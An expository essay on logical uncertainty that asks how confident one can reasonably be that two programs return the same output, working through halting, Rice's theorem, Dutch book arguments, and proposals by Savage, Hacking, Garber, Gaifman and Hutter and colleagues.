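# Credences about programs: how probable is it that two programs return the same output?

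## What it means to ask whether two programs return the same output

Two programs can work in entirely different ways and still return the same output. Whether a particular pair does so is a mathematical fact, like whether 91 is prime. Running the programs will often reveal it, and a proof may do so faster. But runs can be long and proofs hard to find, and people have to act in the meantime. An engineer replaces a slow routine with a fast one before anyone has checked every case. A player faces an opponent that is a program, and she has read its code but cannot compute its move in time. She has to rely on a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

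Working out which credences are reasonable here involves logic, probability theory and decision theory. Researchers call the general topic logical uncertainty, which means uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Someone who has a program's complete text knows, in one sense, everything that determines its output, but she may still have no idea what the output is.

### Programs and halting

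A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without any judgement. It starts from an input and returns an output if it reaches an instruction to stop. Inputs and outputs here are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), but a number can encode a text, a picture or another program. A program halts on an input if its run on that input eventually stops. Some runs never stop. For example, a program that tries one fraction after another until it finds one whose square is exactly 2 will run forever, because no such fraction exists.

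Two small programs will serve as an example throughout. Program A takes a number n and uses a loop to add up the numbers from 1 to n. Program B multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. On input 4, A's total passes through 1, 3 and 6 and ends at 10, and B computes 4 × 5 / 2, which is also 10. With a thirty-digit n, B still needs only a few operations, while A, at a billion additions a second, needs more than a trillion years. Whether two programs return the same output depends only on their results, not on how they compute them or how long they take. Such pairs are not unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* notes that every function that some program computes has infinitely many programs, because one can always pad a program with steps that add a number and then subtract it again.

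The sentence A(x) = B(x) means that programs A and B both halt on input x and return the same output. If either program runs forever on x, the sentence is false.

### Three questions about a pair

"Do these programs return the same output?" can mean several things, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

Suppose first that both programs certainly halt on x, and the only doubt is whether they return the same number. Then we can find out by running both and comparing the results. This method works for every such pair of programs, but it may take a trillion years.

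Now drop the assurance about halting, and ask whether A(x) = B(x). One can still start both runs. If both stop, the answer is in. If one of them is still going after a year, nothing follows, because it might stop tomorrow. Running the programs can therefore confirm a yes but may never confirm a no. One might hope for something cleverer than running them, a program H that inspects the code of any program together with an input and always reports correctly whether the run halts. Alan Turing showed in 1937 that there is no such H, and the argument is short enough to give in full:

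1. Suppose H exists, and returns 1 for runs that halt and 0 for runs that do not.
2. Build a program G that takes a program's code p as input and uses H to check whether program p halts on its own code. If H returns 0, G stops. If H returns 1, G enters an endless loop.
3. Run G on its own code. If G halts there, H must have returned 0, which means that G does not halt there. If G does not halt, H must have returned 1, which means that it does.

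Both cases lead to a contradiction, so H does not exist. A general test for A(x) = B(x) cannot exist either, because we could use it to construct H. To find out whether a program M halts on x, we would test whether the program "run M on x, then return 0" agrees on x with the program that simply returns 0.

The broadest question is whether the two programs return the same output on every input. Checking inputs one at a time never finishes, even when each check is quick, and no algorithm can answer the question for every pair of programs. Given any program M and input m, we can modify B so that, on input n, it first runs M on m, discards the result, and then returns n(n + 1)/2. If M halts on m, the modified program agrees with B on every input. If M doesn't halt, the modified program never returns anything. An algorithm that could test whether any given program agrees with B on every input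 would therefore again decide halting.

That construction is the core of Rice's theorem. If a property of programs depends only on which outputs they return on which inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. Returning the same output as B on every input is one such property. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the result for the set of values a program outputs; textbooks now use the version for full input-output behaviour. He also proved that no general method exists even if every program under test halts on every input.

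Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but Rice remarked that special methods will exist for particular ones. For example, we can prove by induction that A and B agree on every input. Both return 0 on input 0. If they agree on n, then A's total on n + 1 is n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1), which equals (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, B's output on n + 1. But nobody can count on finding such a short proof for another pair.

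### Runs as sentences of arithmetic

Most theories of logical uncertainty assign credences to sentences, so the questions above need a translation. The trick, due to the logician Stephen Kleene, is to encode the entire history of a run as a single number. Let T(a, x, s) hold when s encodes a complete, halting run of program number a on input x, and let U(s) be the output at the end of that run. Checking T for three particular numbers is routine: decode s and compare each step with the program's instructions. If a and b are the code numbers of A and B, then A(x) = B(x) becomes

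∃s ∃t [ T(a, x, s) and T(b, x, t) and U(s) = U(t) ]

or in words, there are numbers s and t that record halting runs of A and B on x, and the two records end in the same output. For agreement everywhere, one puts "for every x" in front. Since addition and multiplication suffice to define T and U, these are ordinary sentences about natural numbers.

The translation also gives a measure of difficulty. Logicians sort questions about numbers into the arithmetical hierarchy by the pattern of "there is" and "for every" in front of a part that a machine can check. A(x) = B(x) needs only "there is", so a yes answer has a finite witness, and the question sits at the level called Σ⁰₁, along with the halting problem. When both programs certainly halt on x, the question can also be written with only "for every", as "for every s and t that record runs of A and B on x, the outputs match". An algorithm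 can decide exactly those questions that can be written in both forms.

Agreement everywhere has the pattern "for every x there are s and t", which is level Π⁰₂, and it is as hard as any question at that level. If the modified program above is changed so that on input n it runs M on n, rather than on one fixed input, before returning n(n + 1)/2, then it agrees with B everywhere exactly when M halts on every input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists halting on every input as complete for Π⁰₂, meaning that a program can translate every other Π⁰₂ question into a case of it. Neither answer need have a finite witness, because a yes covers infinitely many inputs and a no may depend on a run that never ends. *Program Synthesis is $\Sigma_3^0$-Complete* (2024) puts standard software verification, where one shows that a program always terminates and stays within some safety property, at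 the same level.

If both programs always halt, the question drops to Π⁰₁, a single "for every", so checking inputs one by one will eventually find any disagreement. *Complexity of equivalence relations and preorders from computability theory* (Ianovski, Miller and colleagues, 2013) shows that equality is as hard as anything in Π⁰₁ even for programs with a built-in clock that stops them within a time proportional to the square of the input's length. One can see why from a program that, on input n, runs M for n steps and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, and it agrees with the constant 0 on every input exactly when M runs forever.

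### What a theory of arithmetic can prove

Proofs need axioms, and the usual choice is Peano arithmetic. Its axioms fix the basic behaviour of 0, "the next number", addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. The argument about A and B used this principle.

A theorem of Peano arithmetic is a sentence derivable from its axioms. A sentence is refutable if its negation is a theorem, and undecidable if neither it nor its negation is a theorem. (An "undecidable problem", by contrast, is an infinite family of questions that no single algorithm answers.) When two programs both halt on x, the sentence A(x) = B(x) is a theorem if their outputs agree and refutable if they differ, because a proof can write out both runs. If either program fails to halt on x, the sentence may be undecidable.

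Peano arithmetic may be unable to prove or refute the claim that two programs agree on every input. For example, let program C take a number n and return 1 if n encodes a derivation of 0 = 1 from the Peano axioms, and 0 otherwise. Let program Z always return 0. Both programs halt on every input. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, they also agree on every input, and for each particular n, the theory proves that they agree on n. But the sentence "C and Z agree on every input" is equivalent to the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which the theory cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The theory also cannot refute the sentence, assuming that its theorems are true.

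### Credences as prices

Write P(φ) for a reasoner's credence in a sentence φ. The probability axioms, adapted to sentences, require that

- P(φ) is never negative;
- P(φ) = 1 if φ is a theorem of the background theory, for instance Peano arithmetic;
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) if the background theory refutes "φ and ψ".

Credences that obey these rules are coherent. P(φ) and P(not φ) then add up to 1, and sentences that the theory proves equivalent get equal credence.

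The standard way to give these numbers a meaning is through betting. Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if A(x) = B(x) and nothing otherwise. A credence of 0.7 is a willingness to buy the ticket at any price below 70 cents and to sell it at any price above. If someone has credence 0.7 in A(x) = B(x) and 0.5 in its negation, a bookmaker can sell her tickets on both for about $1.20. Exactly one will pay, so she loses about 20 cents whatever the programs do, and the bookmaker need not know anything about them. If instead her credences are 0.7 and 0.3, and the programs in fact disagree, only a bookmaker who has done the computation can be sure of taking her money. Unlike a bet on a horse race, a bet on programs may also never be settled, since a ticket on agreement for every input needs a proof or a counterexample, and it's possible that neither will ever be found.

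The credence in ψ given φ is the conditional probability P(φ and ψ) / P(φ). If a tester has credence 0.8 that two programs agree on the first ten inputs, and 0.76 that they agree on the first eleven, then her credence that they agree on the eleventh, given that they agree on the first ten, is 0.95. The ratio is undefined when P(φ) = 0, which matters when φ concerns the reasoner's own behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent certain not to take some action cannot use this formula to work out the action's consequences, because the calculation gives 0/0.

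Decision theorists use credences to guide choices by calculating each act's expected utility, which is the sum of the values (or "utilities") of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that replacing A with B in a larger system gains 10 units of utility if the two programs agree on every input and loses 100 if they don't. At credence p in agreement, the replacement has expected utility 10p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. Decision theories differ over which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory, for example, uses only the probabilities of what an act would cause.

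### A coin and a computation

A person can have a credence of 0.5 in A(x) = B(x), just as they can in a coin having landed heads. But they can work out what the programs return by thinking, whereas they have to look at the coin to learn how it landed. Demski and Garrabrant describe an idealised video-game player who can hold any game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game will do in response to a given sequence of buttons. Textbook probability theory describes reasoners like him, who have no doubts that thinking alone could remove.

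*Logical Uncertainty*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, notes that air currents and muscle movements determine the result of a coin toss, so we can't distinguish the coin from the program by calling only the coin random. But we can describe a world in which the coin came up tails without contradicting ourselves, whereas it is much harder to make sense of a world in which A and B disagree on input 4.

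The same entry restates this as a bet. Someone with credence 0.5 that the googolth digit of π is odd also has credence 0.5 in whichever answer is false. A false statement of arithmetic implies anything, including that she will win $1 billion, so the bet seems to be worth $500 million to her. But "implies" here means only that "either this answer is wrong or she wins" is a theorem, and she can't recognise it as one before she knows which answer is wrong. Until then she has no reason to put her credence in that sentence much above 0.5, so it gives her no reason to expect the billion dollars.

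The problem with this reply is that the axioms give every theorem credence 1, whether or not anyone has recognised it as a theorem. They therefore require logical omniscience, which is certainty about every consequence of what one believes. Someone who needs a credence because she cannot finish the computation does not meet that requirement. The cases below begin with the simplest version of her problem, uncertainty about a single output, and end with an agent that is uncertain about an output that is its own decision.

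## Two programs for a distant digit of π

Let A and B now be programs that take a number x and return the x-th decimal digit of π. A uses a formula that John Machin found in 1706,

π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239),

and B uses a different one,

π/4 = arctan(1/2) + arctan(1/3).

Each program expands its arctangents into infinite series, adds up terms until further terms cannot change digit x, returns that digit and stops. Let x = 10³⁰, which is further than anyone has run either program. A bettor who can see the code can buy a ticket that pays $1 if A(x) = B(x), or one that pays $1 if digit x is 7.

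The statistician Leonard Savage raised the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). His theory derives a person's credences from their preferences among bets and other acts, provided that those preferences satisfy certain postulates. He conceded that someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year that the same difficulty arises with any logical consequence of what the bettor knows.

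### Why coherence leaves no room for doubt

The axioms for coherent credences don't mention computation, but they fix the credence in every claim about a halting program's output:

1. Program A halts on x. Suppose that it returns 7. A proof in Peano arithmetic can write out the run, so A(x) = 7 is a theorem.
2. Peano arithmetic also proves that a run has only one output. It therefore refutes A(x) = 3, and likewise for every other wrong digit.
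3. Coherence gives the theorem A(x) = 7 credence 1 and the refutable sentence A(x) = 3 credence 0.
4. For the same reason, A(x) = B(x) gets 1 if B also returns 7, and 0 if it returns anything else.

The same standard applies however long the proof is, whether the calculation takes a second or would outlast the sun. A bettor with credence 1/10 in each possible digit is as incoherent as one who doubts that 2 + 2 = 4.

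In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber calls the resulting contrast between logical and empirical ignorance absurd. He argues that not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

### What the bookmaker has to know

The usual defence of the probability axioms is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the bettor's own prices, that together lose her money however things turn out. Garber calls credences coherent if no series of bets made in accordance with them loses in every possible state of the world. Credences that are coherent in this sense provably obey the axioms.

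If the bettor's credence in A(x) = B(x) is 0.73 and the programs do agree, the bookmaker can buy a ticket on agreement from her for 73 cents and collect a dollar. She loses 27 cents in every possible state of the world, because the programs agree in all of them, so this single ticket meets the definition of a Dutch book.

But the bookmaker can plan it only if he knows that the programs agree. How much he has to know varies a good deal from case to case:

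- If she prices a ticket on each of the ten digits at 11 cents, he sells her all ten for $1.10 and pays out $1. He needs to know only that A returns some digit.
- If she prices "A returns 7" at 10 cents and "B returns 7" at 20, he buys the first ticket from her and sells her the second. Either both tickets pay or neither does, so he keeps 10 cents. For this he needs a proof that the two formulas are equal, but he needn't know the digit.
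- If she prices each digit at 10 cents, for both programs, and is certain that they agree, he has to compute the digit.

In the last case the bettor is much like someone betting on a horse race against a man who has bribed the jockey. She should refuse the bet if she can, but losing it doesn't show that she reasoned badly. The two situations differ under the Dutch book argument only because a state in which the other horse wins counts as possible, while a state in which A returns the wrong digit counts as impossible. She can't tell which states are possible in this sense without doing the computation.

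One response is to limit the bookmaker's computational resources. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) models arbitrage, or riskless profit-taking, by traders with such limits. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) bases its theory of logical inductors on a restriction of this kind.

### Credences in agreement before anyone runs the programs

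A sensible bettor who hasn't seen the code knows only that each program returns a digit, and she knows of nothing that links the two programs. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of outputs match, so if she considers all the pairs equally probable, her credence that the programs agree is 1/10.

She could assume less than that. If she thinks B is equally likely to return any of the ten digits, whatever A returns, the probability of agreement is 1/10 even if she strongly suspects that A returns 0. The probability rises if she suspects that both programs return 0. If, for each program, she gives 0 a probability of 1/2 and every other digit 1/18, and still treats the programs as independent, the probability of agreement is 1/4 + 9/324, or about 0.28.

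Next she reads the code and checks the formulas. B's formula takes one line to check. If two angles have tangents 1/2 and 1/3, the tangent of their sum is (1/2 + 1/3) / (1 − 1/6) = 1, so the sum is 45 degrees, or π/4. Machin's formula takes a few more lines. Her credence that the programs agree is now 1, but she still has no idea what the digit is, so each of the ten matching pairs has probability 1/10.

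Often she will be somewhere in between. Suppose that she has checked A's formula, but wrote B's down from memory and is only 70% sure that it equals π. If it does, the programs agree. If it doesn't, B returns a digit of some other number, which she expects to match A's with probability 1/10. So

P(A(x) = B(x)) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/10 = 0.73.

Each of the ten matching pairs gets credence 0.073, and each of the ninety others gets 0.003. If a reliable friend tells her that A returns 7, her credence that B returns 7 rises from 0.1 to 0.73. Her credence in the remembered formula then rises from 0.7 to 0.7/0.73, about 0.96, if B returns 7, and falls to 0 if B returns anything else.

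The 0.7 reflects how much she trusts her memory and doesn't come from the calculation. MacFie expects some subjectivity of this sort to remain in any "semi-rigorous proof", the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's name for an argument that makes a theorem very probable without fully proving it.

The bettor who hasn't seen the code can coherently give agreement a probability of 1/10, because for her "A" names an unknown program, and which program it names is an ordinary matter of fact. Once she has read the code, she can't coherently give the formula she half remembers a probability of 0.7, or agreement a probability of 0.73, because the formula is provably correct.

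It also gives her no sensible way to decide whether to check. Suppose she can bet a dollar at even odds on either agreement or disagreement. With credence 0.73, a bet on agreement has an expected gain of 73 − 27 = 46 cents. If she could find out first, she would always choose the right side and gain a dollar. Finding out is therefore worth 54 cents to her, and she should do it only if it costs less than that. This calculation seems to make the allowance for the cost of thinking that Savage wanted, but it depends on a credence that the axioms forbid. They require her credence to be 0 or 1 already, which makes computing the digit worth nothing to her.

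### Letting credences change through thought

The statistician I. J. Good proposed that a probability may change through thinking alone, and he called such probabilities "evolving". The bettor assigns a probability of 0.73 on Monday, sees the argument about tangents on Tuesday and raises it to 1. Good's proposal is a fair description of what people do, but Garber complains that it gives them too little guidance.

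On his reading, someone who discovers that p entails q must set the credence in q given p to 1 and restore coherence elsewhere as best she can. Suppose that the bettor has not yet noticed that the programs must agree if B's formula equals π, and that her credences are as follows:

| | programs agree | programs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| B's formula equals π | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B's formula does not equal π | 0.03 | 0.27 |

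Once she notices that the cell holding 0.20 is impossible, she has to move that 0.20 to other cells. If she moves all of it one cell to the left, her credence in the formula stays at 0.70 and her credence in agreement rises to 0.73. If she follows the ordinary rule for conditional probability and divides the remaining credences by 0.80, her credence in the formula drops to 0.625 and her credence in agreement becomes about 0.66. If she moves the 0.20 into the bottom row, her credence in the formula drops to 0.50. All three results are coherent as far as the four cells go, and Good's idea gives no reason to prefer one.

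Garber also objects that if people's credences need not reflect logical facts they haven't yet worked out, coherence becomes a goal for the end of inquiry, and the theorems of probability no longer constrain anyone still inquiring. The bettor used those theorems to work out 0.73.

Hacking's repair weakens the axioms by changing what counts as possible. In his sense, a state is possible for a person unless she knows that it doesn't obtain, and she can know p, and know that p implies q, without yet having concluded q. She must give credence 1 to what she knows and add her credences in two sentences when she knows that they exclude each other, but her credences need not reflect consequences she hasn't drawn. This handles Savage's example well, since the bettor may give each digit 1/10, and a bookmaker who knows no more than she does cannot be sure of beating her.

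The drawback is that Hacking's weakened axioms rule out very little. A bettor who hasn't noticed that a program cannot return both 3 and 7 may assign probability 0.5 to each of the ten digits without violating them. Missing such an immediate consequence seems like a mistake, but the axioms don't take into account how many steps a consequence takes to derive. By Hacking's standard, she is no more at fault than someone who has missed a consequence 10³⁰ steps away.

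### Limiting what the credences cover

Garber wanted to keep the axioms in force at every moment, for a reason that came from the history of science. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. If e is the anomaly and everyone is already certain of it, then P(e) = 1, and P(h given e) equals P(h) for any theory h. As the philosopher Clark Glymour had pointed out, it seems to follow that old evidence can never support a new theory. Garber answered that Einstein became more confident because he discovered that his theory entailed the anomaly. A logically omniscient physicist could not have made that discovery, because he would have known of the entailment as soon as he thought of the theory. So a theory of learning from experience also needs an account of learning logic.

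His device is to treat "p entails q" as an atomic sentence, one with no internal structure that the axioms could work on. The bettor must still respect "and", "or" and "not", but nothing forces her credence in "p entails q" to be 0 or 1. One extra condition gives the new sentences some meaning:

P(p and q and "p entails q") = P(p and "p entails q").

In other words, she gives no credence to cases where p is true, p entails q, and q is false.

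Let p state the relevant facts about arctangents, which she is certain of, and let q be "B's formula equals π". She can now have credence 0.7 in "p entails q" and in q, and 0.73 in agreement, without breaking any axiom. When she finds the proof, she conditions on "p entails q" in the ordinary way, and her credence in agreement rises to 1. Her earlier conditional credences determine the effect of the discovery, which Good's idea left open.

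There are two difficulties, and I think both are serious for a theory of programs.

The bettor must still be certain of every sentence that is true by virtue of "and", "or" and "not" alone. A truth table for such a sentence with 300 atomic parts has 2³⁰⁰ rows, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. One can also rewrite any program run of fixed length as a long sentence of this type about the bits in the machine's memory. If her language contains those bits, she must again know the digit.

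The other difficulty is that the extra condition barely constrains what "entails" means, since it would hold just as well if "p entails q" simply meant q. A natural remedy is to require that whenever p entails q and q entails r, p entails r. But a computation is a chain of tiny steps, each obvious to the bettor. If she is certain of every step and must follow this rule, she must be certain of the result.

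The logician Haim Gaifman suggested in 2004 that credences should cover only a limited set of sentences, and that the rules should apply only to deductions that stay inside it. Suppose the bettor's set contains the ten sentences about A's output, the ten about B's, the sentence about B's formula, and whatever she can build from these with "and", "or" and "not". The record of a run to digit 10³⁰ is outside the set, so she may give each digit a credence of 1/10. Once the set contains the fact that A returns exactly one digit, she must still make the ten credences add up to 1. Gaifman's proposal is therefore stricter than Hacking's repair, which excuses whatever she fails to notice.

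Her credences now depend on what she includes in her set. If she adds the few lines about tangents, she has to raise her credence in B's formula from 0.7 to 1. Credences that are coherent on a small set may therefore have no coherent extension to a larger one. Gaifman accepted that credences shift with context in this way. But this approach gives the bettor no reason to prefer 0.73 to 0.01, since the small set permits both.

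### Deducing for ten seconds and then guessing

A forum post, *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, proposes a method for supplying the missing numbers. In its example, a robot has ten seconds to name the last digit of the trillionth prime and gets a cookie if it is right. The robot should end up indifferent between 1, 3, 7 and 9. The method is to deduce as much as possible within a limit, such as ten seconds or a million steps, and then choose the credences with maximum entropy among those that fit the theorems found. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. When the theorems only rule out combinations of truth values, maximising entropy gives every remaining combination the same probability.

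With no theorems at all, each sentence gets 1/2. For ten possible last digits there are 2¹⁰ = 1024 combinations of true and false. Proving that at least one of the ten is correct removes a single combination, and the other 1023 share the probability equally. The post also works through a smaller case with three sentences, A, B and C (sentences here, not programs), exactly one of which is true:

| Proved so far | Combinations left | Credence in A |
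|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8 | 1/2 |
| at least one is true | 7 | 4/7 |
| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1/4 |
| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1/3 |

The last theorem doesn't mention A but still raises the robot's credence in A, so the robot has to keep track of which sentences its theorems connect. Choosing an act is easier because the robot's utilities concern cookies. It never has to work out how good it would be for the trillionth prime to end in a different digit.

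For the two π programs, the method initially gives agreement a probability of 1/2. This falls to 1/10 once the bettor has proved that each program returns exactly one digit and that agreement means a matching pair, then rises to 1 when she proves the two formulas. The programs do agree, so her first correct deductions moved her further from the truth. That is acceptable in itself, because true evidence can mislead anyone. But the early credences are poor even for an ignorant bettor. Before she has proved that the digits exclude one another, she will pay 50 cents for a ticket on each of the ten digits, with $1 paid for the correct one. She would therefore spend $5 on a set of tickets that is certain to pay $1.

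The result also depends on which sentences she starts with and which theorems the search reaches before time runs out. The counting itself becomes a large computation, because N sentences have 2^N combinations. The post acknowledges that listing them is practical only when N is small.

### Measuring how incoherent a credence is

In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) return to Savage's challenge, which they frame as how to represent uncertainty so that one can learn just by thinking or computing. They divide the replies into two strategies. One is to relax the requirement that credences cover a collection of events closed under logical operations, as Gaifman does with his limited set.

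The other strategy uses a character of Good's called the Statistician's Stooge, an assistant who knows all the details of a problem and passes on only some of them. A stooge could hide the code and tell the bettor only that two programs each return a digit. Her 1/10 would then be coherent, as it was before she read the programs. But she would be discarding information, which violates the principle that credences should rest on one's total evidence. Seidenfeld and colleagues identify this violation as the strategy's drawback.

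Their own "modest proposal" is to admit that credences about mathematics are incoherent and to use the rate of incoherence as a guide. The rate compares a guaranteed loss with the size of the bets that produce it. A simple version divides the loss by the total face value of the tickets. If the programs agree, a credence of 0.73 in agreement costs the bettor 27 cents on a $1 ticket, a rate of 0.27. A credence of 1/10 has a rate of 0.9. The rate can therefore show that a person's credence has improved even if they are still far from certain, whereas the Dutch book argument shows only that both credences are incoherent.

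The bettor can only estimate her own rate, though, because she does not know whether the programs agree. If she announces her actual credence of 0.73, she expects a rate of 0.73 × 0.27 + 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.39. If she announces a credence of 1 instead, she expects a rate of only 0.27. In this simple version, she would therefore minimise her expected rate by claiming to be certain of an agreement she had not proved.

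## Two programs that have agreed on every input tried

The question about π concerned a single output. More often, someone wants to know whether two programs agree on every input but has only a list of inputs on which they matched.

Let A be a program that takes a positive integer n and looks for two primes that add up to 2n + 2. It returns 1 if it finds a pair and 0 if it runs out of pairs to try. Program B returns 1 on every input. Both programs always halt. They agree on every input if and only if every even number from 4 onwards is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742. They match on the first ten inputs, since 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, and so on up to 22 = 3 + 19. After these ten matches, how confident should a tester be that the programs agree on every input?

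Suppose that her credence in agreement everywhere was 0.1 before she ran any tests. She spread the other 0.9 over the input at which the programs first disagree, with 0.9/2ᵏ on input k. That is 0.45 on input 1, 0.225 on input 2, and so on. After n matches she can discard every first disagreement up to input n. Later disagreements have 0.9/2ⁿ between them, so

P(agreement everywhere, given n matches) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/2ⁿ).

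For n = 10 this is about 0.991. The result depends heavily on the spread, though. If she gives input k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)) instead of 1/2ᵏ, the weights still add up to 1, but they shrink much more slowly:

| Matches so far | Credence with weights 1/2ᵏ | Credence with weights 1/(k(k + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| 5 | 0.780 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 0.550 |
| 20 | 0.99999 | 0.700 |
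| 1000 | almost exactly 1 | 0.991 |

With the slower weights she needs a thousand matches to become as confident as ten made her before. The weights express how early she expects a disagreement to show up, and she can't learn from the tests whether that expectation was sensible. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, for every n from 2 onwards, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors. A program that returns 1 if this holds for a given n, and 0 if not, first disagrees with B at n = 906,150,257, after more than 900 million matches in a row. Just before that input, even a tester with the slower weights would have put the chance of any disagreement at about one in a hundred million. For some programs, such as those that compute polynomials, tests on random inputs give guarantees that don't depend on a prior, but no such guarantee is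 available here.

### Priors that never learn

Agreement everywhere implies agreement on the first n inputs, so the conditional probability is simply a ratio:

P(agreement everywhere, given n matches) = P(agreement everywhere) / P(n matches).

If the numerator is 0, the ratio is 0 for every n, so a tester whose credence starts at 0 will keep it at 0 however many matches she sees.

It's easy to choose that prior by accident. Suppose she treats each input as an independent coin toss, with probability 1/2 of a match. The first n inputs then all match with probability 1/2ⁿ. The probability of agreement on every input is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, so it must be 0. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, work through this prior with ravens in place of inputs and blackness in place of a match. However many black ravens an observer with this prior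 has seen, she gives the next one an even chance of being black and remains certain that a non-black raven exists.

A more sensible-looking prior has the same defect. Suppose she thinks the programs match at some unknown rate and considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally probable. This assumption gives Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability of another match after n matches is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten matches that is 11/12, and it keeps rising towards 1. But the prior probability that the first n inputs all match is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so agreement on every input again has probability 0. After a million matches she is almost sure of the next one, but gives only about even odds that the next million will all match.

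Both priors first assign credence to sentences about single inputs, and the universal sentence gets whatever credence remains. Hutter and colleagues conclude that a prior must account for quantified sentences from the start, even if its user only wants to predict the next instance.

### Coherent credences as measures over models

A theorem from Gaifman's 1964 work describes all coherent credences, and so helps show which priors over universal sentences are possible. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, that makes all the theory's axioms true. By Gaifman's theorem, the coherent credences are exactly the probability measures over models of the background theory, and the credence in φ is the total probability of the models in which φ is true.

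One direction is easy to prove. Under any probability measure over the models, a theorem has probability 1 because it is true in every model. If the theory refutes "φ and ψ", no model makes both true, so the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their probabilities.

The other direction starts from a coherent P and assigns P(φ) to the set of models in which φ is true. These probabilities add correctly over finitely many disjoint sets, but a probability measure must also add correctly over countably many. By compactness, if infinitely many sentences have no model in common, then some finite number of them already have none, because a proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many premises. So if a shrinking sequence of these sets has an empty intersection, one of the sets is already empty, and no probability is lost in the limit. A standard theorem of measure theory then extends the assignment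 uniquely to all the sets of models that a measure has to cover.

The theorem also shows what coherence leaves open. Some models of Peano arithmetic contain, besides the ordinary numbers, non-standard numbers that are larger than every ordinary number. Program C checks for derivations of 0 = 1, and program Z is constant. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove that C and Z agree on every input, so it has a model in which they disagree. They must disagree at a non-standard number, because Peano arithmetic proves that they agree at each ordinary one.

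A credence that puts probability 0.7 on the ordinary numbers and 0.3 on that model is coherent. It gives probability 1 to the two programs agreeing on the first n inputs, for every n, but only 0.7 to their agreeing on every input.

The Gaifman condition forbids this gap:

P(for all x, φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n)), as n → ∞.

Coherence already guarantees that the left side is no larger than the right, and the condition makes them equal. It treats a universal sentence as amounting to all its instances taken together, whereas a constructive proof of the sentence requires a single method that proves every instance.

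Learning from instances requires the Gaifman condition. Suppose the tester assigns 0.1 to the programs agreeing everywhere, 0.1 to their agreeing on every ordinary input but differing at a non-standard one, and 0.8 to their differing at some ordinary input. As she observes more matches, her credence in the third case approaches 0. But matches are equally likely in the first two cases, so her credence in agreement everywhere approaches 0.5 and goes no higher. Under the Gaifman condition, the second case gets 0, and her credence in agreement everywhere approaches 1.

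### A prior for higher-order logic

Hutter and colleagues set out to find priors that can learn every universal sentence in a rich language. They use Alonzo Church's form of higher-order logic, which starts with two types, truth values and individuals, and adds a type of functions from any type to any other. Its sentences can therefore quantify over functions and properties as well as individuals. If f and g are the functions that A and B compute, then A and B agree on every input exactly when f = g. Hutter and colleagues state the Gaifman condition for equations of this kind. It requires the credence in f = g to be the greatest lower bound of the credences that f and g agree on finite lists of arguments.

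They use Leon Henkin's semantics, in which a variable for functions only has to range over enough functions to give each expression a value, not over all functions. Compactness still holds in this semantics, so the link between coherent credences and measures over models carries over.

They call a model separating if any two different functions with names in the language differ at some argument that also has a name. A model in which f and g differ only at a nameless non-standard number isn't separating. For a countable language, a coherent credence satisfies the Gaifman condition exactly when it gives probability 0 to the set of models that are not separating.

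The other requirement is open-mindedness. Hutter and colleagues name it after Antoine Cournot, who held that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. The strong version requires positive credence for every sentence that has a model, which can conflict with the Gaifman condition. In a language whose only name is a, the sentence "a is red and something is not red" has a model with a second, nameless object. But the Gaifman condition makes "something is not red" no more probable than "a is not red", so the whole sentence gets credence 0. Hutter and colleagues therefore use a weaker version, which requires positive credence only for sentences that have a separating model.

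A credence satisfies both the Gaifman condition and the weaker Cournot condition if and only if it can confirm every universal sentence that has a separating model, meaning that the probability it assigns to the sentence approaches 1 as instances accumulate.

Such credences exist, and the construction is short:

1. List all sentences that have a separating model, as χ₁, χ₂, χ₃ and so on.
2. For each χᵢ, pick one separating model in which it is true, and give that model probability 1/(i(i + 1)). These add up to 1.
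3. Let the credence in any sentence be the total probability of the chosen models in which it is true.

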